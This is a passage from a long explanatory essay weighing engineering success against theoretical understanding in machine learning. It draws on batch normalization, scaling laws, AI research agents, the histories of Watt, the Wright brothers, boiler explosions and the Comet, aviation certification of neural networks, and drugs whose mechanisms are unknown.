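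Engineers who used batch normalization lost nothing when its explanation failed, which supports LeCun's view that a working method does not need to wait for a theory. But the theory had helped Ioffe and Szegedy find the method in the first place. They also needed a smaller explanation to make it work. In early experiments, they computed the normalization separately from the gradient step, and the model blew up. The reason was that subtracting the mean cancels any constant b that a layer adds to its outputs:

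$$(u + b) - \text{mean}(u + b) = u - \text{mean}(u)$$

Gradient descent kept increasing the bias b to lower the loss, but the normalization kept removing the increase, so b grew without limit. Ioffe and Szegedy fixed this by including the normalization in the gradient calculation. This explanation is simple algebra and holds whether or not internal covariate shift matters.

### Speculation and unequal tuning

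In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) used internal covariate shift as an example of speculation presented as explanation. They argued that the 2015 paper seemed to state technical facts but never specified how to measure the change in a layer's inputs, so its central claim was too vague to be true or false. Santurkar and colleagues had to define the shift themselves before they could measure it. Lipton and Steinhardt did not object to intuitions in papers, provided that researchers labelled them as intuitions.

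They also complained that researchers often failed to identify where their gains came from. A method's score depends heavily on tuning, the search for good values of settings such as the learning rate. If a researcher tries hundreds of settings for a new method but copies the old method's score from an earlier paper, the difference between the scores partly reflects how much each method was tuned. In 2017 Melis, Dyer and Blunsom gave several language models the same thorough automatic tuning. The LSTM, a standard design from the 1990s, beat newer designs that had apparently surpassed it. In the same period, Lucic and colleagues at Google compared many versions of the generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images by trying to fool a second network. With enough tuning, most versions reached similar scores.

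Most progress may still have been real, despite these studies. When Salaudeen and Hardt also gave nine image-recognition architectures equal tuning on an unfamiliar dataset, the newer ones still outperformed the older ones. But Nguyen notes that conclusions about which algorithm is best often change with the experimental settings, and that implementations of the same algorithm can perform very differently.

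Melis and Lucic exposed the false gains without a theory of deep learning, using only fair comparisons and a lot of computing time. Their results therefore support the controlled experiments that Rahimi and Recht asked for more than they support a demand for theorems.

### Scaling laws

Large networks are too expensive to tune by trial and error, so researchers have a strong reason to predict results in advance. Scaling laws let them do this. For a family of similar networks, the loss on new data falls as a power of the number of parameters N, as long as training data and computing time are not in short supply:

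$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

N_c and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Similar laws hold for the amounts of data and computation. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that α was about 0.076 for language models, so multiplying the number of parameters by ten multiplies the loss by about 10^(−0.076), or 0.84.

Imagine a team that trains a language model with 1 million parameters and measures a loss of 4.00, then trains one with 10 million and measures 3.36. The ratio is 0.84. A model with 1 billion parameters is two more factors of ten away, so the team can predict a loss of

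$$3.36 \times 0.84^2 \approx 2.37.$$

The loss here reflects the probability the model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next. A loss of 3.36 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3.5%, and 2.37 to about 9%. The team can decide whether that improvement is worth the money before paying for the large model.

Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations, most of which appeal to structure in the data, but none can reliably predict the exponent for realistic networks before anyone measures it. Scaling laws also leave open how far the pattern will continue.

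The simple formula must fail eventually, because it predicts that the loss will approach zero, and no model can predict every next word of human writing. Suppose the loss approaches a floor of 1.7 instead. A curve with that floor can pass through the team's two measurements just as well, but it predicts a loss of about 2.56 for the billion-parameter model instead of 2.37. For a model with a trillion parameters, it predicts about 2.0 instead of 1.4. More measurements would help the team choose between the curves, but an explanation of where the exponent and the floor come from would help more, because the team could also use it to predict when a new kind of data or architecture would change those values.

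### Carrying settings from small networks to large ones

Rules for choosing the learning rate are closer to being explained by a mechanism. In a network set up the usual way, the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider, so the best value for a narrow network is too high for a wide one.

A rough calculation explains why. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input is about 1 and a training step moves every weight by about the learning rate in the helpful direction, the small changes add up. With 256 inputs and a learning rate of 0.004, the neuron's output changes by

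$$256 \times 0.004 \approx 1.$$

With 4,096 inputs, the same learning rate changes the output by about 16, which may be far too much. Dividing the rate by 16 brings the change back to 1.

Theorists have analysed how whole networks train as their width goes to infinity. Apart from settings where training diverges or achieves nothing, they found only two kinds of behaviour. Either the features inside the network hardly change from their random starting values, or the network learns new features, as good networks do in practice. The rules that produce the second kind are called maximal update parametrization. Under these rules, the best learning rate stays nearly the same at every width, so engineers can find it on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

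In 2022 Yang and colleagues used this method to tune a language model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of OpenAI's GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as training the large model once. This is probably the clearest case of theory improving everyday practice. But Simon and colleagues point out that the theory concerns infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the transfer works so well at ordinary widths.

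The rule for adjusting the learning rate to the batch size is a smaller example of what a mechanism adds. Practitioners knew that if they made each batch four times larger, they could usually multiply the learning rate by four and get nearly the same training. Theorists later derived this rule by treating gradient descent as a smooth path with random jolts. Malladi and colleagues applied the same approach to adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each parameter, and derived that a batch four times larger calls for only twice the learning rate. Someone who knew only the original pattern would have had no reason to expect the change. How the rule changes with the optimizer is the kind of question about altered conditions that Woodward uses to test understanding.

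### Where theory pointed the wrong way

Researchers would sometimes have done worse by following the theory they had. According to classical statistics, a model that is too small misses real patterns, while one that is too large fits the noise in its training data and does badly on new examples. This implies that researchers should avoid networks with enough parameters to fit every training example perfectly, including the mislabelled ones.

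In 2019 Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as the classical account predicts. The error peaks near the size at which the model can only just fit all its training data, then falls again, often below its earlier minimum. Theorists have since reproduced the second fall in models simple enough to analyse. But practitioners were already building very large networks because they scored well, and they might have stopped at the first minimum if they had waited for theory to support going further.

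LeCun's argument is strong here because a mistaken expectation can do more harm than having none. The classical account's mathematics was sound, but people applied its lesson to networks much larger than those it described well.

### Whether a theory of deep learning is emerging

Simon and colleagues see a theory emerging, which they call "learning mechanics". They expect it to resemble the physics of gases, which predicts pressure and temperature without following each molecule. Their evidence includes scaling laws, the rules for settings, the infinite-width results and simplified networks that people can analyse exactly. They also cite signs that networks with different architectures and training data learn similar internal features, although the measured similarity depends on how researchers compare them.

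Research on the curvature of loss surfaces shows how a measured pattern can lead to a partial explanation. In a simple valley-shaped loss surface, ½hx², x is the distance from the bottom and h measures how sharply the valley curves. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step lands higher up the opposite side and training should fail. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found that when networks train on their whole dataset at every step, the sharpest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there while the loss continues to fall. Damian and colleagues later explained that training doesn't fail because real loss surfaces are not simple valleys, and the growing jumps push the network towards places where the surface curves less sharply. Nobody has fully explained why the curvature rises.

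This result also complicates the second explanation of batch normalization. Sharpness during training depends partly on the learning rate, so the network's design alone does not determine how smooth the loss is.

Much of this work studies networks far simpler than the ones people use. A deep linear network, for instance, can compute nothing more complicated than a single layer could, because every layer only multiplies and adds. Its training is still complex enough to be instructive. LeCun compared such choices to looking for lost keys under a street light. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* replies that this makes sense for someone who wants to understand the terrain, who can start where it is well lit and work outwards.

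Sceptics doubt that theorists will get far enough, because they have sought a theory for decades without success and can analyse only networks that are primitive compared with a large language model. Simon and colleagues answer that deep learning's practical success is recent, that experiments on networks are unusually cheap and precise, and that other sciences also took decades to develop. They concede that a theory of large language models will take a long time, and for now they hope for theories of particular parts, such as the learning rate.

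Nguyen is more doubtful. He thinks most regularities in deep learning hold only in closely related settings, unlike gravity, which both pulls objects to the ground and keeps the Moon in orbit. He regards scaling laws and the infinite-width results as exceptions. He also suggests that there may be no short description of a network's computation that people could understand.

The evidence so far favours local theories over a unified one. Simon and colleagues propose testing any theory of scaling laws by using it to calculate the exponents from the data, the architecture and the training method before measuring them. No theory yet passes this demanding test in realistic settings.

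### Research by AI agents

While theorists work on these problems, AI systems have begun to do much of the experimental work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. Each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although available computing power had also grown.

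OpenAI's November sequel, *The jagged frontier*, updated the measurements. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increase does not measure ability alone.

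The agents mostly carry out research that people have planned. In September, OpenAI's staff still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined how agents reason when they do more of the work themselves. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific fields. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the ions dissolved in a liquid. In 68% of the records of the agents' work, the agent gathered evidence and then ignored it. Agents changed their minds in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of the records.

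The agents often succeeded on tasks with a known procedure, although they ignored evidence even more often on these tasks than on others. They did much worse on hypothesis-driven tasks, where they had to work out what was happening. On two of these, the chance that an agent would succeed in all of four to six attempts was below 5%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that such agents' reasoning cannot justify their results. The results on the harder tasks were also unreliable, so they would not be justified even if, as a reliabilist might argue, reliable results are justified however the agent reasoned.

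The study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind the best models of late 2026, so its percentages probably do not describe current agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the steps in the agents' written records, including its own, and those records may leave out some of the models' reasoning. The more lasting finding is that testing only the final answers would not have shown how the agents reached them.

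Agents could widen the gap between results and understanding by making trial and error easier. Suppose that retraining the same network with a new random seed changes its score by a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and that agents test 1,000 changes with no real effect. The best of these changes will appear to improve the score by about one point by luck alone. A team that keeps whatever scores best will adopt it, and someone may then invent an explanation for it, as researchers did before agents existed.

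But the same agents could run the checks that researchers often skip because they are slow and expensive. Retraining the apparent winner with ten new seeds would reveal most of the false gain that came from lucky seeds. Agents could also tune the old method as thoroughly as the new one, remove each part of the new method in turn, or add noise to test a proposed explanation, as Santurkar and colleagues did. Whether agents narrow the gap will depend largely on how much of their time researchers assign to such checks, and a researcher who only wants a higher score has little reason to assign any.

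## Engineering: working devices before theory

LeCun was roughly right to say that the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. Neither James Watt nor the Wright brothers had the general theory that now explains their machines. But they measured carefully and understood part of what they were building, so their example offers limited support to a researcher who has only a score.

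### What Watt knew

In the winter of 1763, Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, was repairing a model of a Newcomen engine, a type that had pumped water out of British mines for fifty years. In this engine, steam fills a cylinder, a jet of cold water condenses it, and atmospheric pressure pushes the piston into the partial vacuum. The model ran out of steam after a few strokes. Watt measured the steam and found that each stroke used several times what the cylinder could hold. Most of the steam was condensing on metal that the cold water had just chilled.

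He was also surprised by how much cold water a little steam could heat. His colleague Joseph Black explained that steam gives up a large amount of heat when it condenses, even though its temperature does not change. Black called this latent heat. In modern figures, a kilogram of steam releases about 2,257 kilojoules as it condenses at 100°C, and heating a kilogram of water from 10°C to boiling takes about 377, so

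$$\frac{2{,}257}{377} \approx 6.$$

One kilogram of steam can therefore heat roughly six kilograms of cold water to boiling. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so the cylinder could stay hot. His engines burned about a third as much coal as Newcomen's for the same work.

Watt therefore knew why the old engine wasted steam and why his change would help. He didn't know that heat is a form of energy, or that there is a limit to how much work any engine can get from it. The French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first argument for such a limit in 1824, five years after Watt's death. Carnot still thought of heat as a fluid that passes through the engine unchanged. Physicists later corrected this but kept his main conclusion, that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. In modern form, the largest share of the heat that an engine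 can turn into work is

$$1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h},$$

where T_h is the temperature of the heat source and T_c that of the condenser, both in kelvin. With a boiler at 373 K and a condenser at 313 K, the limit is 16%, and Watt's engines reached only a few percent. Heating the boiler to 473 K raises the limit to 34%.

Cornish engineers had already found by trial that high-pressure steam, which is hotter, saved coal, so Carnot's theory mostly confirmed their existing practice. It was more useful to people considering unusual designs. Some nineteenth-century inventors hoped to improve efficiency by replacing steam with ether or hot air, but the formula shows that changing the fluid can't raise the limit if the temperatures stay the same. In the 1890s, Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory to design an engine that heated air by compressing it. He had to abandon his original cycle, but by 1897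 he had an engine that turned about 26% of its fuel's energy into work, well above any steam engine of the time.

LeCun's comparison with Watt and Carnot is a fair reply to anyone who demands a general theory first. But Watt had correctly explained the wasted steam and checked his explanation by measurement, whereas the engineers who adopted batch normalization had an explanation that was probably wrong and that nobody had tested.

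### The Wright brothers' tables

The glider that Wilbur and Orville Wright flew in 1901 produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They had used a standard formula,

$$L = k\,S\,V^2\,C_L,$$

in which S is the wing area, V the speed and C_L a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The constant k converts all this into pounds of force. The accepted value of k was 0.005, which went back to the eighteenth century, and the values of C_L came from tables by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal.

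The Wright brothers came to suspect both the value of 0.005 for k and Lilienthal's tables. With that k, a wing of 300 square feet at 20 miles an hour, with a C_L of 0.5, should lift 300 pounds. They calculated from their own flights that k was closer to 0.0033, which gives only 198 pounds. Lilienthal's tables were fairly accurate for wings shaped like his, but the Wrights had applied them to wings of a different shape.

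In the autumn of 1901, the Wright brothers built a wooden wind tunnel about six feet long and tested some 200 miniature wings in it. They made full tables of lift and drag at a range of angles for nearly fifty of them. The tables showed that long, narrow wings were more efficient than short, broad ones. The brothers' 1901 glider had wings about three times as long as they were deep. Their 1902 glider had wings more than six times as long as they were deep, and it flew as they had calculated. Theorists did not publish a good account of why long, narrow wings do better until the end of the First World War.

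The propeller required more reasoning. Shipbuilders had used screw propellers for decades, but they worked mostly from workshop recipes that varied between builders. These recipes were tolerable for ships, which still move with a poor propeller, but an early aeroplane with a heavy engine and a poor propeller might never leave the ground. McDaniel's *1903 Wright Propellers* describes how the brothers ran further wind-tunnel experiments in early 1903 and concluded that a propeller is a wing that revolves in a circle. This small piece of theory let them use what they knew about wings to design a propeller.

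### Durand and Lesley's propellers

The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti used the term "parameter variation" for measuring how a device performs while systematically changing its defining dimensions or the conditions in which it runs. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, he drew on case studies from aeronautics to argue that engineering produces knowledge of its own and does not just apply what scientists have discovered.

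His best-known case is a long series of propeller tests at Stanford University. William Durand and his colleague Everett Lesley began them in 1917 for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government's aviation research body. Durand explains in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* that they wanted to derive design factors from models spread fairly regularly over the whole field of propeller design. They made 48 model propellers, each three feet across, and measured the thrust and the turning force in a wind tunnel. The models combined three values for the pitch, which is how steeply the blade is angled, with two values for each of four other features (3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48). An engineer can compare many pairs that differ in only one feature to see what that feature does. A second round of tests, in Durand and Lesley's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers,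 II*, added sixteen more shapes and a propeller with adjustable pitch.

To use such results for a full-sized propeller, a designer has to know which conditions on the model correspond to which conditions in flight. Durand used what he called the law of similitude. Leaving some smaller effects aside, two propellers of the same shape have the same efficiency when they have the same value of

$$J = \frac{V}{nD},$$

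where V is the speed of the air, n the number of turns per second and D the diameter. Suppose a three-foot model turns 25 times a second in a wind of 40 miles an hour, or 58.7 feet per second. Then J is 58.7 ÷ 75, or about 0.78. A nine-foot propeller of the same shape turning 20 times a second has the same J at about 96 miles an hour, so the model's efficiency in the tunnel is an estimate of the big propeller's efficiency at that speed. The designer doesn't need to know how the air moves around the blade. But he does need a reason to believe that J is what matters, and the reason comes from physics.

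Durand and Lesley also checked whether model results held for full-sized propellers. In *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* (1926), they compared five full-sized propellers in flight with models of similar shape. The efficiencies were close, but thrust and power were 6% to 10% higher in flight than the model tests predicted, a difference designers could correct for once they knew about it.

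Durand also used theory. He designed the fan for his wind tunnel by Stefan Drzewiecki's method, which treats each strip of a blade as a small wing. But when Durand and Lesley compared the theory with their measurements in *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory*, they found that several of its corrections rested on uncertain assumptions and called the general situation "far from satisfactory". Designers trusted the tables more than the theory. Theorists also used the tables to study how propellers work. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* found that, in flying conditions, the speed of the air behind a propeller increased linearly with the speed of the blade tips, both measured relative to the speed of flight.

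Vincenti's account supports people who defend unexplained success, because it describes a respectable method that works without a complete theory. But benchmarking is a poor imitation of that method. A benchmark gives each model one number, usually for one mixture of conditions, and a high number doesn't show what would happen if the conditions changed. A designer could use Durand and Lesley's tables to find how a slower aircraft or a wider blade would affect a propeller's performance, and could see where the measurements stopped.

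Scaling laws are the part of machine learning most like the propeller tables, because researchers vary a network's size step by step and record the loss. Systematically varying the conditions in which a model works is much harder. Durand could name the handful of propeller features that matter. If twenty features of a photograph might affect a diagnosis, and each could take only two values, there would be more than a million combinations to test. Nobody had even thought to list the features that served as shortcuts in hospital X-rays.

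### Exploding boilers

Watt distrusted high-pressure steam and kept his boilers close to atmospheric pressure. After his patent expired in 1800, engineers such as Richard Trevithick in Cornwall built engines that worked at several times that pressure. These were smaller and more powerful, but their boilers sometimes exploded. One of Trevithick's engines exploded at Greenwich in 1803, killing four men. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, and more than 1,100 people died.

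For a long time people disagreed about why steam boilers exploded. One popular theory was that red-hot boiler plates split water into gases, including hydrogen, which then ignited. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to test such ideas on small boilers. It found no support for the hydrogen theory. Ordinary steam pressure was enough to burst a boiler if the water was low, the safety valve was faulty or the iron was weak, and owners and inspectors could do something about these problems.

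Congress introduced boiler inspections for steamboats in 1838 and strengthened them in 1852. Few such laws covered boilers on land, and around 1900 hundreds of them were still exploding in the United States every year. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The boiler had a crack inside a riveted seam, where the overlapping plates hid it from inspectors. Massachusetts passed rules for building boilers two years later, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code, which covered such things as steel quality, plate thickness and safety valves. Explosions became rare even though boiler pressures kept rising.

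By 1905 thermodynamics was half a century old, but it hadn't prevented any of this, because engineers can't use it to predict where a plate will crack. The knowledge that saved lives was about metal, seams and careless operation, and much of it came from examining wreckage. Machine learning could also end up with a general theory that doesn't help prevent failures, if theorists explain why training succeeds before anyone can explain why a particular model fails.

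### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, which entered service in 1952, was the first jet airliner. It flew so high that its cabin had to be kept at a much higher pressure than the air outside, which stretched the metal slightly on every flight. Engineers had known since the early railways about fatigue, in which repeated loading breaks metal that would easily bear the same load once. In 1953 de Havilland tested part of a Comet cabin by repeatedly pressurizing and depressurizing it, and it lasted about 18,000 cycles, more than the aircraft would make in its working life.

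In January 1954, a Comet that had made about 1,290 flights broke up near Elba, killing 35 people. After modifications, the airline put its Comets back into service in March. In April, another broke up near Naples after about 900 flights, killing 21.

Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then put the cabin of another Comet in a large tank and pumped water in and out to imitate flights. Air would have made the cabin explode when it failed, destroying the evidence. Water hardly compresses, so the cabin would only split. It failed after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including 1,230 real flights before the test. The split started at the corner of a window, where the measured stress was about 70% of the metal's breaking strength, much more than the designers had calculated. Wreckage the navy recovered from the sea off Elba also had a fatigue crack, next to an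 opening in the cabin roof.

De Havilland's own test had gone so well because an earlier strength test had made the specimen more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft in service. Before beginning the 18,000 cycles, the company had pumped the same piece of cabin up to twice its working pressure, which permanently stretched the metal at the window corners. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed those spots, cancelling part of the tension in every later cycle.

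Pneumonia networks that succeed by recognising the hospital pass their tests in much the same way as de Havilland's test cabin did. The cabin test was demanding, and de Havilland recorded its result correctly, but the specimen differed from the real aircraft in a way nobody knew was important. Understanding how metal behaves around a hole would have revealed the problem, whereas more cycles on the same specimen would not. Later engineers developed methods for calculating how fast a crack grows, so airlines can schedule inspections to find it in time.

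### Allowing for ignorance

Engineers rarely know exactly how strong a part is or how much load it will meet, so they make it stronger than their calculations require. The safety factor is the load that would break the part divided by the load it should carry. The wall of a cylindrical boiler has to resist a stress of

$$\sigma = \frac{pr}{t},$$

where p is the steam pressure, r the radius and t the thickness. Take a boiler with a radius of 0.75 metres, a pressure of 1 megapascal and steel that breaks at 380 megapascals. With a safety factor of 5, the stress must stay below 76 megapascals, so the wall has to be about 10 millimetres thick. With a factor of 3.5, 7 millimetres is enough.

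The American boiler code began with a safety factor of 5. The factor fell to 4 in the middle of the twentieth century and to 3.5 in 1999, as steel became more uniform and engineers got better at calculating stresses and finding flaws. The reduction roughly measures how much extra steel engineers had needed because they knew less. Aircraft designers normally use a factor of only 1.5, since a heavier aeroplane may be useless, and they compensate with much more testing and analysis.

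A safety factor protects only against the kind of error its users anticipate. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin to hold two and a half times its working pressure, more than the rules required, but that margin was meant for a single large load rather than thousands of small ones.

Redundancy is the other common precaution. If each of two pumps has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a flight, and the failures are independent, both will fail on one flight in a million. Independence is hard to achieve. The Ariane 5 rocket carried a backup navigation computer, but both computers ran the same software, and a number too large for that software to handle shut down the backup and then the main computer.

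Neither precaution transfers easily to neural networks. An engineer who is unsure about a boiler can specify a thicker plate because thickness reliably adds strength, but nobody knows of a comparable quantity in a network. More parameters or more data may raise a network's average score without stopping it from relying on a shortcut. Running two networks side by side also helps less than it seems, because networks trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, as the ImageNet models did.

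### How far the history supports each side

LeCun is right that engineers can build useful devices before a theory explains them. If Watt had waited for thermodynamics, mine owners would have lost decades of cheaper pumping, and nobody in 1901 could have calculated a good wing from first principles. Watt's engine also helped the theory develop, since Carnot was trying to explain machines that already existed.

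Some of LeCun's other examples are weaker. Radio did come before information theory, as he says, but James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves in the 1860s, about twenty years before anybody produced them. LeCun also says that the computer came before computer science, but Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before the first electronic computers were built. Most inventions come after some of the relevant theory and before the rest. LeCun's list also omits the many inventors who built without understanding and failed, such as those who tried to make perpetual motion machines.

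Watt, the Wrights and Durand all ran controlled experiments of the kind Rahimi and Recht wanted, so much of this history also supports the critics. The disasters followed when engineers took a working design into conditions they did not understand, such as higher pressures and higher altitudes. In both cases, people made the technology much safer by finding out how it failed, without abandoning it or waiting for a complete theory. Engineering history therefore supports building first, but it gives little support for postponing the explanation once lives depend on the product.

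### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation regulators have had to decide how to treat parts that nobody can fully explain. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, engineers write down what the program must do, link each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out, and check that every line serves a requirement. Then they test every part of the program. For example, if a line sounds an alarm below 500 feet, they need at least one test below that height and one above it.

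Neither check works for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot link individual parameters to requirements. Measuring how much of the program the tests have exercised is also pointless, because almost any input sends numbers through every neuron, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) adds that a network may give different answers to the same input. This is true of language models that choose their words partly at random, but a network with fixed parameters can give the same answer every time, and its parameters would still not correspond to any requirement.

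The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes a process called learning assurance. Its concept paper of March 2024 defines this as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The component must also perform as required on new data and under disturbances. The developer first defines the conditions in which the component will work, known as its operational design domain, and shows that the data cover them. The developer then tests the trained model on independent data. Developers must also quantify how much worse the model might do on new data, record how each version came from its data and training run so that an investigator can trace a fault, and check that the model behaves the same way on the aircraft's own computer. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) draws the process as a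 W by adding a second V, for data and training, to the V that engineers traditionally use to picture design followed by testing.

Engineers therefore maintain traceability by tracing the model to its data instead of tracing code to requirements. EASA also asks for explanations suited to engineers, investigators and pilots, but it accepts that people may not always be able to open the "black box" and wants other safeguards where they can't. In September 2026, EASA suggested that AI tools supporting safety work on the ground may not need approval if somebody independently checks every output.

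Showing that data cover a domain is close to what Durand did with propellers. *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026) tests a method on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system whose inputs are a few quantities such as the difference in height between two aircraft and their rates of climb. Engineers can divide the possible values of these inputs into a grid, but they can't do the same for everything a camera might see on approach to a runway. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that EASA sets objectives but gives little guidance on how to define the domain or which tools to use.

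None of this is settled law yet. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that comments closed in March, that the agency had not yet responded to them, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA published a draft extension of its concept paper, covering reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present.

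The industry's own standard is also unfinished. The American body SAE International (which calls it ARP6983) and its European counterpart EUROCAE (ED-324) have worked on it together since 2019. Their joint committee's presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reports that the first vote drew about 1,800 comments and that the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee missed that date, and its page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

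The US Federal Aviation Administration has a more basic objection. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency worries the standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. It wants measurements of the model itself, such as its expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The objection seems sound, because a careful process can still produce a bad model, but the Comet is a warning against relying only on tests of the finished product.

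Both the draft standard and EASA's guidance exclude the most dangerous uses for now. Aviation grades components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. The first version of the standard covers only models that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. EASA excludes levels A and B, citing limited experience and a lack of accepted methods.

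Simple arithmetic shows why testing alone could not fill the gap. If a system fails at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, engineers need about

$$n = \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

hours without a failure. Regulators expect catastrophic failures to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, so a test would have to run for three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years. For the failures typical of level C, the usual limit is about one in 100,000 hours, and 300,000 hours of testing would do. A hundred copies running together could finish that in about four months.

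One of the first learned components to go through the American process is rated lower still, at level D. Collins Aerospace trained a small neural network to replace a slow algorithm that recommends a cruising altitude, and agreed with the Federal Aviation Administration on what evidence would be enough to certify it. The network only suggests an altitude, which the pilot can ignore.

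## Medicine: treatments that work for unknown reasons

Aviation regulators have so far kept learned components out of decisions that could kill people, but doctors have long made such decisions without a full explanation. Surgeons operate on patients under anaesthetics whose mechanism is still disputed, and psychiatrists prescribe lithium without knowing how it steadies mood. Defenders of opaque models often cite these cases. They argue that it seems inconsistent for a hospital to give patients drugs nobody can explain but refuse them an accurate diagnosis because it came from a model nobody can explain.

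### Lithium, anaesthetics and paracetamol

Lithium entered psychiatry through a mistaken theory. In the 1940s, the Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a substance in the body was poisoning manic patients. To test this, he injected guinea pigs with uric acid, using its lithium salt because that dissolved easily. The animals became calm, possibly because the lithium was making them ill. Cade then gave lithium to ten manic patients, who improved. The review *Lithium Therapeutic Functions* reports that lithium protects against both mania and depression and lowers the risk of suicide, but that its mechanism is not fully known.

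Researchers have proposed many explanations for how lithium works. One theory, which dominated research for two decades, is that lithium blocks an enzyme that cells need to recycle inositol, a substance involved in signalling. Overactive nerve cells would then run short of inositol first. Another theory is that lithium dampens a chemical messenger called cyclic AMP. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* objects that if this were the main mechanism, chemists should have been able to make useful drugs that target it more precisely, and they haven't. In 1996 two teams found that lithium also inhibits an enzyme called GSK-3. But that enzyme acts on more than a hundred other molecules, according to *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, so the discovery left many possible explanations.

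Anaesthesia is a similar case. Around 1900, Hans Horst Meyer and Charles Ernest Overton found that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in fat, the less of it is needed. Researchers inferred that anaesthetics disturb the fatty membranes of nerve cells. *Inhaled Anesthetics* describes problems with this theory: the correlation is only approximate, some fat-soluble substances do not anaesthetize, and two mirror-image forms of the same molecule can act on receptors with different strength. *Touch, light, wounding* recounts that in 1984 Nicholas Franks and Bill Lieb found the same correlation in a firefly protein that contains no fat.

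Researchers have since turned to proteins, especially the ion channels that control electrical signals between nerve cells. Kale, Goldstein and Pandit reviewed 310 laboratory studies in *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?* (2026) and found that most anaesthetics act on many targets, although textbooks often name them after one. Even a complete list of targets would not explain why the combined effect is a loss of consciousness.

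British shops and pharmacies sell nearly 6,300 tonnes of paracetamol a year, according to an estimate in *Paracetamol and NSAIDs in Cancer Pain Management*. Researchers once thought the drug relieved pain by blocking a brain enzyme they named COX-3, but *Paracetamol* reports that later studies largely failed to confirm that this enzyme matters in humans. Researchers now think the brain converts paracetamol into the compound AM404, which affects several pain pathways. The drug's popularity has made its benefits seem better established than they are. In a 2014 trial of about 1,650 people with acute back pain, those given paracetamol recovered no faster than those given a placebo.

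Doctors know useful things about these drugs even though they can't fully explain why they work. They know that the kidneys remove lithium, so they check its level in the blood and take extra care if a patient becomes dehydrated. They also understand how paracetamol does harm much better than how it relieves pain. The liver turns part of each dose into a toxic compound, which glutathione neutralizes until an overdose uses up the supply. Doctors treat overdoses with acetylcysteine because the body can make more glutathione from it.

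The law does not require drug companies to know how their products work. Since 1962, American law has required them to show through well-controlled studies that a drug is effective, as well as showing that it is safe. European law also requires evidence of quality, safety and efficacy. An American application must discuss the drug's scientific rationale, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, but a company can have a reason for trying a drug without establishing its mechanism. For older drugs, under the US rules in the eCFR, an online edition of federal regulations, the label must state if the mode of action is unknown.

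### How a randomized trial works without a mechanism

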